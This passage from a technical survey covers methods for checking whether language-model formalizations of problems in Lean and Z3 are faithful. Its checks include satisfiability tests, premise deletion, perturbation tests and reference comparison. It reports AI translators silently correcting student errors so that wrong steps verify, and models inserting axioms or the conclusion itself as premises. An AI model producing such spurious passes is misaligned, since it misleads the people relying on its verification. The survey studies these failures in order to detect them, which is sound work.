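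One problem in an early version of CombiBench had a condition meant to specify that N was the shortest period of a sequence. It required that the sequence not repeat after any number of steps smaller than N. This included zero steps, after which every sequence trivially repeats, so the hypotheses were contradictory and a prover could finish with a vacuous proof.

Other defects make a problem impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 statements with proven faults, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. By contrast, some statements in the ProofNet benchmark were weaker than the original exercises, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of defect might therefore produce a plausible overall score even though some of its problems are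 too easy and others are impossible.

Some departures from the text are not defects in this sense. One exercise in ProofNet asks for a proof that, for any linear map on a finite-dimensional vector space, the space has a subspace that meets the map's kernel only at zero and that the map sends onto its whole range. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The theorem still holds if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's mathematical library does, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that it needs the hypothesis. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise, so any proof of it also solves the exercise. An auditor who uses the equivalence standard would still have to mark it as unfaithful, which is a reason to record whether a mismatch makes the statement stronger or weaker.

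A faithful translation can also preserve an error in the source. A ProverBench problem gives x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ as the general solution of an equation, where u = y − 2x. Substituting u into the equation gives u² − 3x² = 1, so x and u should be swapped in the solution before anyone formalizes the problem.

### A translator that corrects students' mistakes

When the task is to check someone's reasoning, a translation can be unfaithful by improving on the original. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks students' linear algebra proofs. The student writes in ordinary mathematical language, a language model turns each step into a Lean statement, and the system tries to prove it. The student then sees the system's rewording of each step, marked green if the proof succeeded.

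Experts reviewed every step from 23 study sessions and found that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. It was therefore about eleven times as likely to mistranslate a step when the student had made a mistake, which is when a checker is most needed.

Twelve of the unfaithful translations arose because the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the dimensions of two matrices no longer matched. Lean does not compile such a statement, so the system used the error message to try again until the statement compiled, and the easiest fix was to put the transpose back. The prompt instructed the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but the compiler's feedback led it to correct the mistake. As in the logic pipelines, the repair loop raised the execution rate, but here it did so by removing the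 error that the system was supposed to find.

The resulting Lean proof is valid and its theorem is true, but a green mark beside the student's step is wrong. Guo and colleagues report accuracy only for steps that the system translated faithfully, because they think measuring it for the others makes no sense. Among the faithfully translated steps, the system accepted only one incorrect step. This figure is a fair test of Lean and the surrounding software, but a student deciding how far to trust a green mark also needs to know about the 22.

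Students often noticed when the system's version of a step differed from their own. They recognized 83% of unfaithful steps as unfaithful, and in 11 revisions the system's unwanted correction led them to their mistake. In three cases they missed the difference, usually because the step was green and they were focused on steps with error messages.

A few students learned more from the comments in the Lean code. One found that a verified step was true only because both sides equaled zero, which was not the reason the student had in mind. Another found that the system had used the final conclusion to prove a step, and that this step had also passed verification.

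### One line and 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function ζ(s), whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, but the statement of the theorem takes one line. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

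The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof the next day. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where experts had examined it. Volunteers put it in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that it was the same as the theorem at the end of Alpöge's proof. Several other programs checked the proof's 17 million lines, so people had to judge only the statement.

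Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release's five main theorems rely on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. This rules out an extra axiom like the one GPT-5 added in Case 177.

Even a one-line statement can contain a mistake. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page about the release's statements, examines the effect of removing each condition. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The condition that s is not 1 is unnecessary, because Mathlib's definition gives the zeta function a value of about −0.977 there. Mathematically, the function has no value at 1, but in Lean every function must have a value everywhere. If that arbitrary value had been 0, leaving out the condition would have made the hypothesis false for a reason that has nothing to do with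 prime numbers.

The line also depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe developing that definition and the formal statement, well before anyone had a proof. They also used the definition to prove known facts about ζ, such as ζ(2) = π²/6 and Euler's formula connecting it to the primes. These results are good evidence that the definition describes the right function, and they don't depend on the proof that later needed it. Peregrin and Svoboda similarly judge a formula by the arguments it supports.

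Other theorems have much longer statements. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Xena estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions are essential to the statement, and reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is strong evidence against some errors. If the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, leaving one out would make it false. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that mistake.

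The meaning of even a short statement can change when the library changes. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, published a version of the proof that has about 76,000 lines and uses a different version of Mathlib. The file of statements is identical in the two releases, but some of the lower-level definitions it relies on differ. Sutherland, whom Artificial Wasteland quotes, had not formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. An auditor should therefore record the exact library version with the statement.

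## Checks a solver can run on the formalization itself

Before checking every formula against the text, an auditor can run five tests that take seconds and need neither a reference formalization nor a second translation.

### Satisfiable premises

In the first test, the auditor gives Z3 the premises without the question and checks whether they can all be true together. If the result is "unsatisfiable", as it is for E4, any proof from the premises is vacuous. A timeout doesn't count as a pass, because the premises may contain a contradiction that the solver hasn't reached.

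Developers who judge a system by its accuracy have little reason to run this test, which would have lowered accuracy on ProverQA by 1.5 points. Ganguly and colleagues trained one model on examples that had passed tests for trivial or ungrounded formalizations, and another on examples for which the solver only had to return a verdict. On five hard benchmarks, the two models got 58.5% and 58.3% of their attempts right, respectively.

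Satisfiable premises can still rule out too much. E2 passes the satisfiability check because a world in which nothing flies is possible. One more query per predicate can help detect this. For flying, the solver adds "something can fly" to the premises and tests them again. With E2 the result is "unsatisfiable", although the text about penguins allows a flying parrot.

Z3 can rarely decide whether the hypotheses of an advanced Lean theorem are consistent, so Mei and Douglas (2026) test the finished proof instead in *Beyond LLM Judge*. They replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and check whether the same proof still compiles. If it does, the proof would work for any conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory.

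They added this test because of a case involving the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The source lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane by their distance from the origin, but the Lean statement listed them by increasing real part. The real parts of these zeros get arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first in that order, and the hypotheses contradict each other. Lean accepted the proof, and every other method in the comparison, including several language-model judges, accepted the statement.

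The placeholder test can miss a defect that the satisfiability test catches. If the prover happens to prove E4's verdict from A2 and A3 alone, the proof stops compiling once the placeholder is in, so E4 passes. The placeholder test can also raise false alarms. On 617 statements from research-level projects, Mei and Douglas got 12 warnings from this test and a related one for trivial proofs. Experts confirmed 4 as defects and dismissed the other 8.

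### Contradictions in the source text

A satisfiability test can fail even when the translation is correct, because the problem itself may be contradictory. The seven contradictory FOLIO problems that Kim and colleagues found come from two stories, one of which is the story about James and the lab. In the other, anyone who works in student jobs needs to earn money. A later sentence says that Hannah works in student jobs and that, if she needs to earn money, she does not need to earn money. Together, these statements imply that Hannah both needs and does not need to earn money.

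The solver can't distinguish a contradictory story from a bad translation, but it can narrow down which premises the auditor needs to check. If every premise has a label, Z3 can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a contradictory subset of the premises. The core may contain more premises than necessary, so the auditor should delete premises until every one left is needed for the contradiction. This leaves two formulas for Hannah's story, each of which matches a sentence, and all four premises for E4, where "all birds fly" matches no sentence.

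Several groups have cleaned up the FOLIO dataset. *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) found defects in one part of it, including inconsistent premises, ambiguous problems and wrong labels. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* corrected 8.4% of the labels and used Z3 to check that the new labels agree with the corrected formulas. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) ran the theorem prover Vampire on FOLIO's expert-written formulas and sent inconsistent premises to two language-model agents for diagnosis and repair.

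Automatic repair makes sense for a typo in a formula, but if the story itself is contradictory, making the formulas consistent makes them unfaithful to it. The system in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) runs this risk because it has a language model revise the axioms whenever the prover finds a contradiction. It would be better to tell the user that the premises conflict. At least one dataset, LogicNLI, has a "paradox" label for premises that imply both a sentence and its contrary, as *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) explains.

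### Proving both sides

In the second test, the solver tries to prove both the query and its negation, even if the first attempt succeeds. If it proves both, the premises are contradictory.

This test would find the same contradictions as the satisfiability test if both had unlimited time. Under a time limit, either may find a contradiction that the other misses, so it's worth running both.

The main system of Canoğlu and Qara stops at the first proof, so it labeled all of its vacuous cases True. Their simpler comparison system, which translates the whole problem at once, tries to prove both the statement and its negation. It returns True or False if exactly one attempt succeeds, and Uncertain otherwise. This avoids answers of True that are correct only by luck, but it also labels contradictions Uncertain, the label meant for questions the text leaves open. The auditor should record contradictions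 and open questions separately.

Kim and colleagues also used a variant in which the model wrote a new formalization for each direction. In this variant, success in both directions can also mean that the two formalizations disagree. Both directions succeeded for 7 to 11 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and the prompt. After Kim and colleagues removed eight problems with faulty premises or labels, no such double successes remained for three of the four combinations of model and prompt, and four remained for the other. On FOLIO, then, the test mostly exposed defects in the dataset.

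An ambiguous question can have the same effect. In their other dataset, one question is "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?", and the premises imply that it was sunny and that Alex did not get sunburnt. The answer is yes if the question means "if Alex got sunburnt, was it sunny?" and no if it means "did Alex get sunburnt, and was it sunny?"

### One surviving answer

Multiple-choice questions allow a stronger test, because exactly one option should be right. The solver tests each option, and the auditor counts how many pass. Any count other than one is a failure, and its meaning depends on the question.

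| Question | An option survives if | No option survives | Several options survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which must be true? | the premises entail it | premises probably too weak | premises probably too strong, or contradictory |
| Which could be true? | it is satisfiable together with the premises | premises probably too strong, or contradictory | premises probably too weak |

*Draft-and-Prune* builds its pipeline around this test. It requires that at least one option survives ("existence") and that no more than one does ("uniqueness"). It describes a failure of existence as a contradiction and a failure of uniqueness as ambiguity. These descriptions fit "could be true" questions but are reversed for "must be true" questions, where contradictory premises entail every option and so violate uniqueness.

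For each problem, a language model drafts up to 20 plans in prose. A plan lists the objects and variables and explains how each sentence should become a constraint. The model then writes one program per plan, with up to two rounds of repair if the program doesn't run. The system discards every program that fails the existence or uniqueness check and takes a majority vote among the rest. The variety comes from the plans, because the model samples them at random but writes the code with as little randomness as possible.

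On the law-school questions, discarding programs that failed the test raised GPT-4's accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4% with the same 20 plans. Without the test, going from 10 plans to 20 added less than a point, so more attempts alone don't explain the gain. On three easier datasets the test made almost no difference, because accuracy was already above 98%. GPT-4 is an old model, and stronger models have less to gain. With 10 plans, DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.8%, compared with 83.0% with chain-of-thought, but Kimi-K2.5 scored about 95.5% with either method.

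The results for a single program are more informative about spurious answers. GPT-4 got 41.8% of the law-school questions right without the test and 36.4% with it. The 5.4-point difference, about 13% of the right answers, must have come from programs that left no option or several. This estimate is rough, because the 41.8% varied by about 2.5 points between runs. A solver can flag such answers without a reference formalization.

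A wrong program passes the test if it happens to leave exactly one option. Even with 20 plans, GPT-4's final answer was wrong on 51 of the 230 questions. No program passed on 19 of those, and on the other 32, programs that left a single wrong option passed and won the vote. Some right answers may also come from faulty programs, but *Draft-and-Prune* doesn't count them.

The test also assumes the question is sound. The same paper found one law-school question that didn't belong to its text and eight others with wrong labels. For Pip, the test adds nothing, because exactly one of True, False and Uncertain applies whenever the premises are satisfiable.

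### Deleting premises

If the verdict is True or False, the auditor can find which premises it depends on by deleting them one at a time and rerunning the solver each time. A premise is needed if deleting it changes the verdict.

| Deleted premise | Faithful version | E2: lost condition | E3: conclusion replaces rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (A1) | False | False | False |
| Second (A2 or its replacement) | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
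| Third (A3) | Uncertain | False | False |

The faithful version needs A2 and A3. E2 needs only its faulty version of A2, "nothing can fly". E3 lacks A2 and doesn't need A3, because the inserted conclusion is enough. In both faulty versions, the verdict doesn't depend on Pip being a penguin. Anyone who reads the text can see that it should, since "no penguin can fly" doesn't mention Pip.

Deleting premises one at a time can miss an inserted conclusion if the real premises are still there. When the model adds ¬F(pip) to A1, A2 and A3, the verdict has two separate proofs, and no single deletion blocks both. The auditor should also test whether any premise proves the verdict on its own. This test would have flagged DeepSeek-R1's answer in Case 177, where the translated premise was identical to the theorem. Some texts do state the answer outright, so the auditor should read a flagged premise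 before deciding whether to reject it.

E1 passes because its reversed rule plays no part in the proof.

An Uncertain verdict has no proof to inspect, so the auditor can instead use Z3 to generate two example situations, one where the query is true and one where it is false, and compare them with the text. In the FOLIO problem about Heinrich Schmidt, one of these situations would make Schmidt a "NaziGermanPolitician" who isn't German, and a reader would immediately notice the missing information.

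### Changes between formalizing and proving

If one stage writes the formalization and another proves the result, the auditor should use a plain text comparison to find any differences between the premises the first stage wrote and those the second stage used. A changed formula is harmless if the solver can show that it is logically equivalent to the original. A new premise is harmless if the original premises entail it. With any other change, the proof may solve a different problem.

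The comparison has to allow more changes to the query. If the first stage wrote F(pip) as the theorem, the second has to prove ¬F(pip) to answer False. In the two-stage experiment of Kim and colleagues, besides adding axioms, GPT-5 negated the theorem in 26 cases and changed it otherwise in 25. Kim and colleagues treat the negations as corrections to the direction of proof and the other theorem changes as minor. A comparison that rejected every difference would therefore raise many false alarms.

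Comparing the formalization between stages can't reveal a mistake that was there from the start, such as DeepSeek-R1's premise in Case 177, which was the same in both stages. The check also can't be run on a system that writes the formalization and proof in one pass, because there is no earlier version to compare.

### What passes every check

The table assumes that the faults in E1 to E5 date from the first stage, so the stage comparison passes all five.

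| Version | Premises satisfiable? | Both sides provable? | Labels that apply | Premises needed for False | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: reversed rule | yes | no | one | A2, A3 | passes |
| E2: lost condition | yes | no | one | "nothing can fly" | flagged by deletion |
| E3: conclusion replaces rule | yes | no | one | the inserted conclusion | flagged by deletion |
| E4: extra premise | no | yes | two | A2, A3 | caught by satisfiability |
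| E5: two wrong signs | yes | no | one | its second premise, A3 | passes |

A cleverer query would not catch E5, because a solver works only with the formulas, and E5's formulas are faithful if F means "cannot fly". Any check that rejected them would also reject that faithful formalization.

Similarly, E1 is a faithful formalization of a text that begins "all birds are penguins". E2 and E3 would be faithful to some other text too, and deletion exposes them only because someone compares the list of needed premises with the text about Pip. Finding the mistake in E1 also requires something outside the formulas, such as the original sentence or another question about Pip.

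## Changing the problem to see whether the answer changes

One right answer may be luck, so it is weak evidence that a formalization is faithful. But if a formalization isn't equivalent to the faithful one, the two will give different answers to some other question. A perturbation test looks for such a question. The auditor changes the problem in a way that has a known effect on the answer, runs the solver again and checks that the answer changes as it should.

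Suppose the text about Pip said "Pip is a bird" instead of "Pip is a penguin". Then we couldn't tell from the text whether Pip can fly, so the right answer would be Uncertain. The auditor makes the same change in each faulty formalization, replacing P(pip) with B(pip), and leaves the other formulas unchanged.

This change exposes four of the five wrong formalizations. The solver returns False for E1, where the reversed rule makes every bird a penguin, for E2, where nothing can fly, and for E3, where the conclusion is still among the premises. It returns True for E4, where all birds fly. For E5 it returns the correct answer, Uncertain, because the false rule about penguins doesn't apply to a bird that may not be a penguin.

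| Change to the problem | Right answer | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | False | False | False | False | depends on proof order | False |
| "Pip is a bird" replaces "Pip is a penguin" | Uncertain | False | False | False | True | Uncertain |
| New question: can some penguin fly? | False | False | False | Uncertain | contradictory | True |
| New fact: Rio is a bird that can fly | False | contradictory | contradictory | False | contradictory | False |

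Asking whether some penguin can fly exposes E5 if whoever writes the new question uses F for "can fly". If the model writes it and gets the sign wrong again, the solver returns False and E5 goes undetected. The fact about Rio has no bearing on Pip, so it leaves the right answer unchanged, but it contradicts the premises of E1 and E2.

### Fictitious tables and test databases

The idea predates the pipelines that now need it. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, studied small programs that answer questions about tables from Wikipedia. Their training data contained only the questions and the right answers. A search found an average of about 25,000 programs per question that gave the right answer, many of them spurious.

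In one example, the table lists an athlete's competitions and the question is where the last first-place finish occurred. A correct program finds the last row with a first place and returns its venue, Thailand. Two spurious programs also return Thailand. One picks the first-place finish with the longest time, and the other subtracts one from the last year in the table, 2008, and returns the venue for 2007.

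Pasupat and Liang generated 30 fictitious tables per question by reshuffling or resampling the entries in each column. In one table, the last first-place finish is in China but the first-place finish with the longest time is in Germany, so the first spurious program gives the wrong answer. They grouped programs that gave the same answers on all 30 tables into classes, with an average of 1,237 classes per question. They then chose the five tables likely to rule out the most classes and paid people to answer the question for each table.

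When the answers came from a program known to be correct, the five tables eliminated 98.3% of the spurious programs. When paid workers supplied the answers, the tables eliminated 92.1%, counting only the questions where the correct programs survived. In 9% of cases the workers' answers eliminated the correct programs, because of mistakes, odd data such as a death before a birth, or a different reading of the question. Allowing one disagreement reduced the number of questions with no surviving program, but the tables then eliminated only 78% of spurious programs. These rates apply to an exhaustive list of programs, so they don't predict how many of a language model's mistakes the same tables would catch.

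Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, adapted the approach to SQL database queries. They had a correct query for each question, so they needed no human answers for the altered databases. To find databases that would reveal mistakes, they made an average of 94 near-misses of each correct query, for instance by changing "age at least 34" to "age over 34". Those two queries return different results only if the database includes someone aged exactly 34. They generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout and kept those that distinguished the correct query from a near-miss not already caught by another database, which left 42 per query on average.

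The database supplied with the benchmark failed to distinguish 5% of the near-miss queries from the correct query. After 1,000 random databases, about 1% remained, and most of those were equivalent to the correct query. Zhong and colleagues then rescored 21 systems and found that checking on the original database alone had overstated accuracy by 6.5 points on average, and by 11.0 points on the hardest questions. For a system that scored 70%, a 6.5-point overstatement would mean that about 9% of its right answers were spurious. The researchers also warned that the test could lose its value once developers optimized for it.

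Later, *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced random databases with a solver that searches for a small database on which the generated query and the reference query return different results. The measured accuracy of ten systems on the BIRD benchmark fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. However, the reference query was often the one at fault. For a question about patients with an abnormal protein level, all ten systems wrote queries that differed from the reference, which didn't exclude everything it should have because of an error in its condition.

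The problem persists. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a query that passed even though it lacked an instruction to remove duplicates, because the benchmark's database happened to contain none. Asking a language model to imagine a database that would expose a mistake was more accurate overall than comparing results on the benchmark's data, but it still rejected about 32% of correct queries. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a test that instead ran queries on data with extra rows added, which should have left a business figure unchanged. The figure changed for eight of nine deliberately faulty queries and for none of the four sound ones. The test was small and covered only one kind of mistake, double counting.

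### Editing the formalization or translating again

An auditor can change either the formulas or the text of a problem. Replacing P(pip) with B(pip) in the existing formulas tests the existing formalization. Changing the corresponding sentence in the text and having the language model translate the whole problem again tests the translator, because the new formalization may have different faults, or none.

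The two tests can disagree about E3. Suppose the model solves each problem informally and writes its answer into the premises. When the text says only that Pip is a bird, the model's informal answer will be that the question is open, so it will leave the conclusion out and get the right result. Translating again therefore won't expose this habit when the model's informal reasoning is right. Editing will, because the old conclusion stays in the premises.

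Editing can also miss faults, because it tests only the formulas it leaves in place. If the auditor changes "no penguin can fly" to "all penguins can fly" and replaces E2's second premise with a correct formula for the new sentence, the fault disappears along with the old formula. It's therefore best to change several sentences in turn.

Some changes don't help the auditor judge the formalization. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 81 FOLIO problems and on versions in which earlier researchers had swapped key nouns for implausible ones without altering the logic. In the Pip problem, such a swap might turn the penguins into teapots. The models translated each version afresh using LINC, the pipeline of Olausson and colleagues, and accuracy changed by less than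 five points for every model. When the same models answered directly, accuracy fell by 11 to 41 points.

This is good evidence that the pipeline depends less on familiar content, though it was less accurate than direct answers on the original problems. It isn't evidence of faithful translation, because a solver's verdicts don't depend on predicate names. E1 to E5 would all return the same verdicts if the problem were about teapots instead of penguins. Equal accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. With one model, LINC scored 66.67% on both versions, or 54 of 81 problems, but it may not have solved the same 54 each time.

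Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that it checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as they should be, which helps when nobody knows the correct output for any one of them. With ordinary language, it is hard to be sure how the outputs should be related. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which draws on about 560,000 such tests of three language models, reports that false alarms are hard to avoid because a paraphrase or a misspelling can accidentally change the meaning.

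*LGMT* (2026) reduces this risk by altering the logical formulas first, so that the effect on the answer is certain, and then having a language model write the new text. The language model may still misstate the altered formula in English. The method tests models that answer directly, but it would also suit a pipeline whose problems come with reference formulas.

### What several right answers are worth

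As before, let f be the share of formalizations that are faithful and g the probability that an unfaithful one gives the right answer. Suppose that an unfaithful formalization also passes each of k further tests with probability g, independently of the others, and that faithful ones always pass. Among formalizations that answered the original question correctly and passed all k tests, the spurious share is

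(1 − f)gᵏ⁺¹ / (f + (1 − f)gᵏ⁺¹)

With f = 0.70 and g = 0.40, three further tests reduce the number of spurious formalizations in every 100 from 12 to fewer than one, and the spurious share falls from 15% to about 1%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a fault that has no effect on one question often has no effect on the next. As calculated earlier, g is 0.40 if one unfaithful formalization in ten has a harmless fault and the rest are guesses. If the harmless faults are harmless in every test, the tests remove only the lucky guesses.

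| Further tests passed | Spurious share if tests are independent | Spurious share if one unfaithful formalization in ten always passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4.1% |

In the last column, the share can never fall below 4.1%. Ten more questions about which animals can fly won't reveal that E1 has "all penguins are birds" backwards if none of the proofs uses that rule. A better plan is to use near-misses, as Zhong and colleagues do. For each formula, the auditor lists the likely mistakes, such as a reversal, a lost condition or a wrong sign. For each mistake, the auditor then includes a question whose answer would differ under the correct formula, such as "Is Pip a bird?" for the reversed rule.

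More tests also raise more false alarms. If a faithful formalization fails each test 5% of the time, because the expected answer is wrong or the altered text is ambiguous, then 14% of faithful formalizations will fail at least one of three independent tests. A failed test is therefore a reason to read the formalization, but doesn't prove it wrong.

### Two examples for every rule

Testing the formalization of each sentence separately makes it less likely that a fault goes untested. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025), the language model writes two concrete examples for each constraint, one that the constraint allows and one that it rules out. Z3 then checks that the formula is satisfiable with the first example and unsatisfiable with the second.

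One law-school question is about technicians in a repair shop, where Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A correct formula must allow an example in which Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, and rule out one in which both repair televisions. A faulty formula that required only *some* type of machine not to be shared would fail because it allows both examples.

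For "all penguins are birds", the examples might be that Rio is a penguin and a bird, and that Rio is a penguin but not a bird. E1's reversed rule permits both, so the method catches the error that every test without a reference missed. E2 is harder to catch because the obvious examples for "no penguin can fly" are a penguin that can't fly and one that can, and "nothing can fly" handles both correctly. Only an allowed example about something other than a penguin, such as a flying parrot, would expose the error.

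The system counts an answer as verified if every constraint passes and the program meets some general conditions, such as returning a single answer. With GPT-4 it verified 50 of the 230 law-school questions (21.7%). Of these answers, 47 matched the recorded label, and Raza and Milic-Frayling traced the other three mismatches to wrong labels. On FOLIO it verified 51 of 204 problems, with one mismatch, again due to a wrong label. They call this perfect precision, but with no errors in 50 cases the Wilson interval for the error rate still extends to 7%. More importantly, they measured whether the verified answers were right, so a spurious formalization that passed the checks and gave the right answer would count as a success.

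GPT-3.5 gave five wrong answers that passed verification, and these show how the tests fail:

- In two cases the examples didn't cover the mistake. One formalization merged "nice" and "kind" into a single predicate, and no example described someone who was one but not the other.
- In one case, the model negated "Fiona is quiet" in both the program and the example, so the two agreed.
- In two cases, the program contained a constraint that wasn't in the problem. The method takes its list of constraints from the program, so an invented premise like the one in E4 gets its own examples and passes them.

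The same model writes both the examples and the program, though Raza and Milic-Frayling describe them as independent. An example is easier to write than a general rule, but in a sample of failed verifications, the program and the example were both wrong in 23.3% of cases. The program alone was wrong in 53.3%. Only the example was wrong in 10%, so those failures were false alarms.

### Letting a person decide one case

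When two formalizations of the same sentence disagree, a solver can use the disagreement to build a test. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) does this for assertions, which are statements about what a piece of code should do. Its example is that after an item is inserted into a list at a valid position, the value at that position is the inserted item.

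A language model writes five formal versions. The system, Monty, fuzz tests the code by running it on many automatically generated inputs, to separate the versions that always hold from those that sometimes fail. It also scores how well each version matches the sentence and keeps the best one from each group. If both groups have a good candidate, Monty looks for an input on which the two differ and asks the programmer whether the intended assertion should hold there. In the list example, that input is `null`, an empty value.

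Keeping the failing version matters because a system that assumed the code satisfied every assertion would discard a faithful translation whenever the code had a bug or the programmer was mistaken.

Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 tasks from 22 Java classes. A program that knew the correct formalization stood in for the programmer. On the main set of 416 tasks, the first answer from the model Qwen2.5-Coder was a correct formalization 75.0% of the time. When Monty gave an answer, it was correct 91.6% of the time. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer, since the share of all tasks it solved rose only to 75.7%. Questioning the programmer contributed very little, because it could have led to the correct formalization in only nine of the 416 tasks.

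On 66 deliberately wrong assertions, the same figure was 61.3% with the model GPT-oss and 22.7% with Qwen2.5-Coder. In more than two-thirds of these tasks, none of Qwen's five candidates was correct, so no choice among them could have helped. Liu and colleagues suspect that language models are biased toward assertions that look valid.

### Steps made wrong on purpose

*FaithformBench* measures that bias in mathematics. It takes 12,784 steps from solutions that experts had marked as free of errors, and a language model makes a small change to each step so that it no longer follows. A system translates both versions into Lean, and a prover tries to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a correct step is false, the benchmark calls this error induction. If the translation of an incorrect step is true, this is a silent correction, like the restored transposes in the system for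 checking students' proofs.

One step assumes that 3ˣ = 5. The altered version changes the number 45 to 51, which makes the step false. The translator Kimina had correctly treated x as a real number in the original, but it treated x as a natural number in the altered version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption was contradictory and the false step had a vacuous proof.

The benchmark combines the failures into a lower bound on the share of unfaithful translations:

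½ × (share of correct steps refuted) + ½ × (share of altered steps proved) + (share of all translations that fail to compile or never appear)

If 4% of a system's correct steps were refuted, 30% of its altered steps were proved and 10% of its translations failed, at least 27% of its translations would be unfaithful. This bound depends on the altered steps being wrong. Three language models judged 97.8% of them to be wrong, and leaving out the rest changed no system's score by more than 0.01.

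Four of the eight systems were specialized translators, and all four silently corrected many steps. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made fewer silent corrections. Goedel had the lowest bound of the specialized translators because it seldom spoiled a correct step and its output rarely failed to compile, but it also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. Anyone using such a system to find mistakes should therefore look at silent corrections separately.

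A low bound is much weaker evidence than a high one. The paper describes a hypothetical translator that writes 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one. It would score perfectly, even though its output preserves only whether each step was valid. This repeats E3, with the verdict in place of the translation.

### Probing what a theorem implies

Mohammad and Sheikh test a formalized theorem by its consequences. A language model proposes statements, called probes, that should or shouldn't follow from the theorem in the text, and Lean checks whether the same holds for the formal version. To get useful probes, they first make a wrong version of the theorem, for instance by dropping a hypothesis or swapping two quantifiers, and then prompt for probes that distinguish it from the original.

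With false alarms held at 3%, the probes caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements in a benchmark of theorems altered by fixed rules. Testing whether Lean could prove the statement caught 41.2%. The comparison favors the probes because they target the same four kinds of change that the benchmark's rules introduce. On 384 statements written by a language model, agreement between the method and experts had a kappa of 0.77, close to the 0.81 between experts.

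In their theory, as above, if each probe reveals a mistake with probability α, then k independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − α)ᵏ. For mistakes about the type of an object, they estimate α at 0.31. Eight independent probes would then catch 95% of these mistakes, and the full 32 would catch practically all of them. The probes actually caught 66%, about as many as three independent probes would. Timeouts in Lean explain some of the shortfall. Another likely cause is that a language model also translates the probes and may get the same type wrong in them.

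A more basic limit is that all theorems are equivalent when Lean can use its whole library, so with unlimited time no probe could distinguish one theorem from another. This matters for swapped quantifiers, a mistake that Mohammad and Sheikh themselves consider especially dangerous. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function f on a non-empty compact set has a point x where f(x) is at least f(y) for every y in the set. Swapping the quantifiers leaves only the claim that for every y there is an x with f(x) at least f(y), which is trivially true because x can be y.

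In the two successful cases that Mohammad and Sheikh describe in detail, the faulty statement was false. In a third case, the text was about groups and the formal version was about monoids, which are like groups except that elements needn't have inverses. The theorem is that a structure-preserving map is injective if it sends only the identity to the identity. This is false for monoids. The map from pairs of natural numbers to their sum sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. All the probes passed, and Mohammad and Sheikh class the difference as a matter of convention that probes cannot detect, but a single probe about this map would have exposed the mistake.

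## Comparing the formalization with a reference

E1 and E5 pass every check that uses only the formulas, but a solver can expose both if it also has a correct formalization. Many benchmarks include one, called the reference formalization, for each problem. The auditor has the solver try to prove the system's formalization (the candidate) from the reference, and the reference from the candidate. If both attempts succeed, the two are logically equivalent. Users' new problems rarely come with a reference, so this comparison is mainly a way to measure how well a system translates before anyone relies on it.

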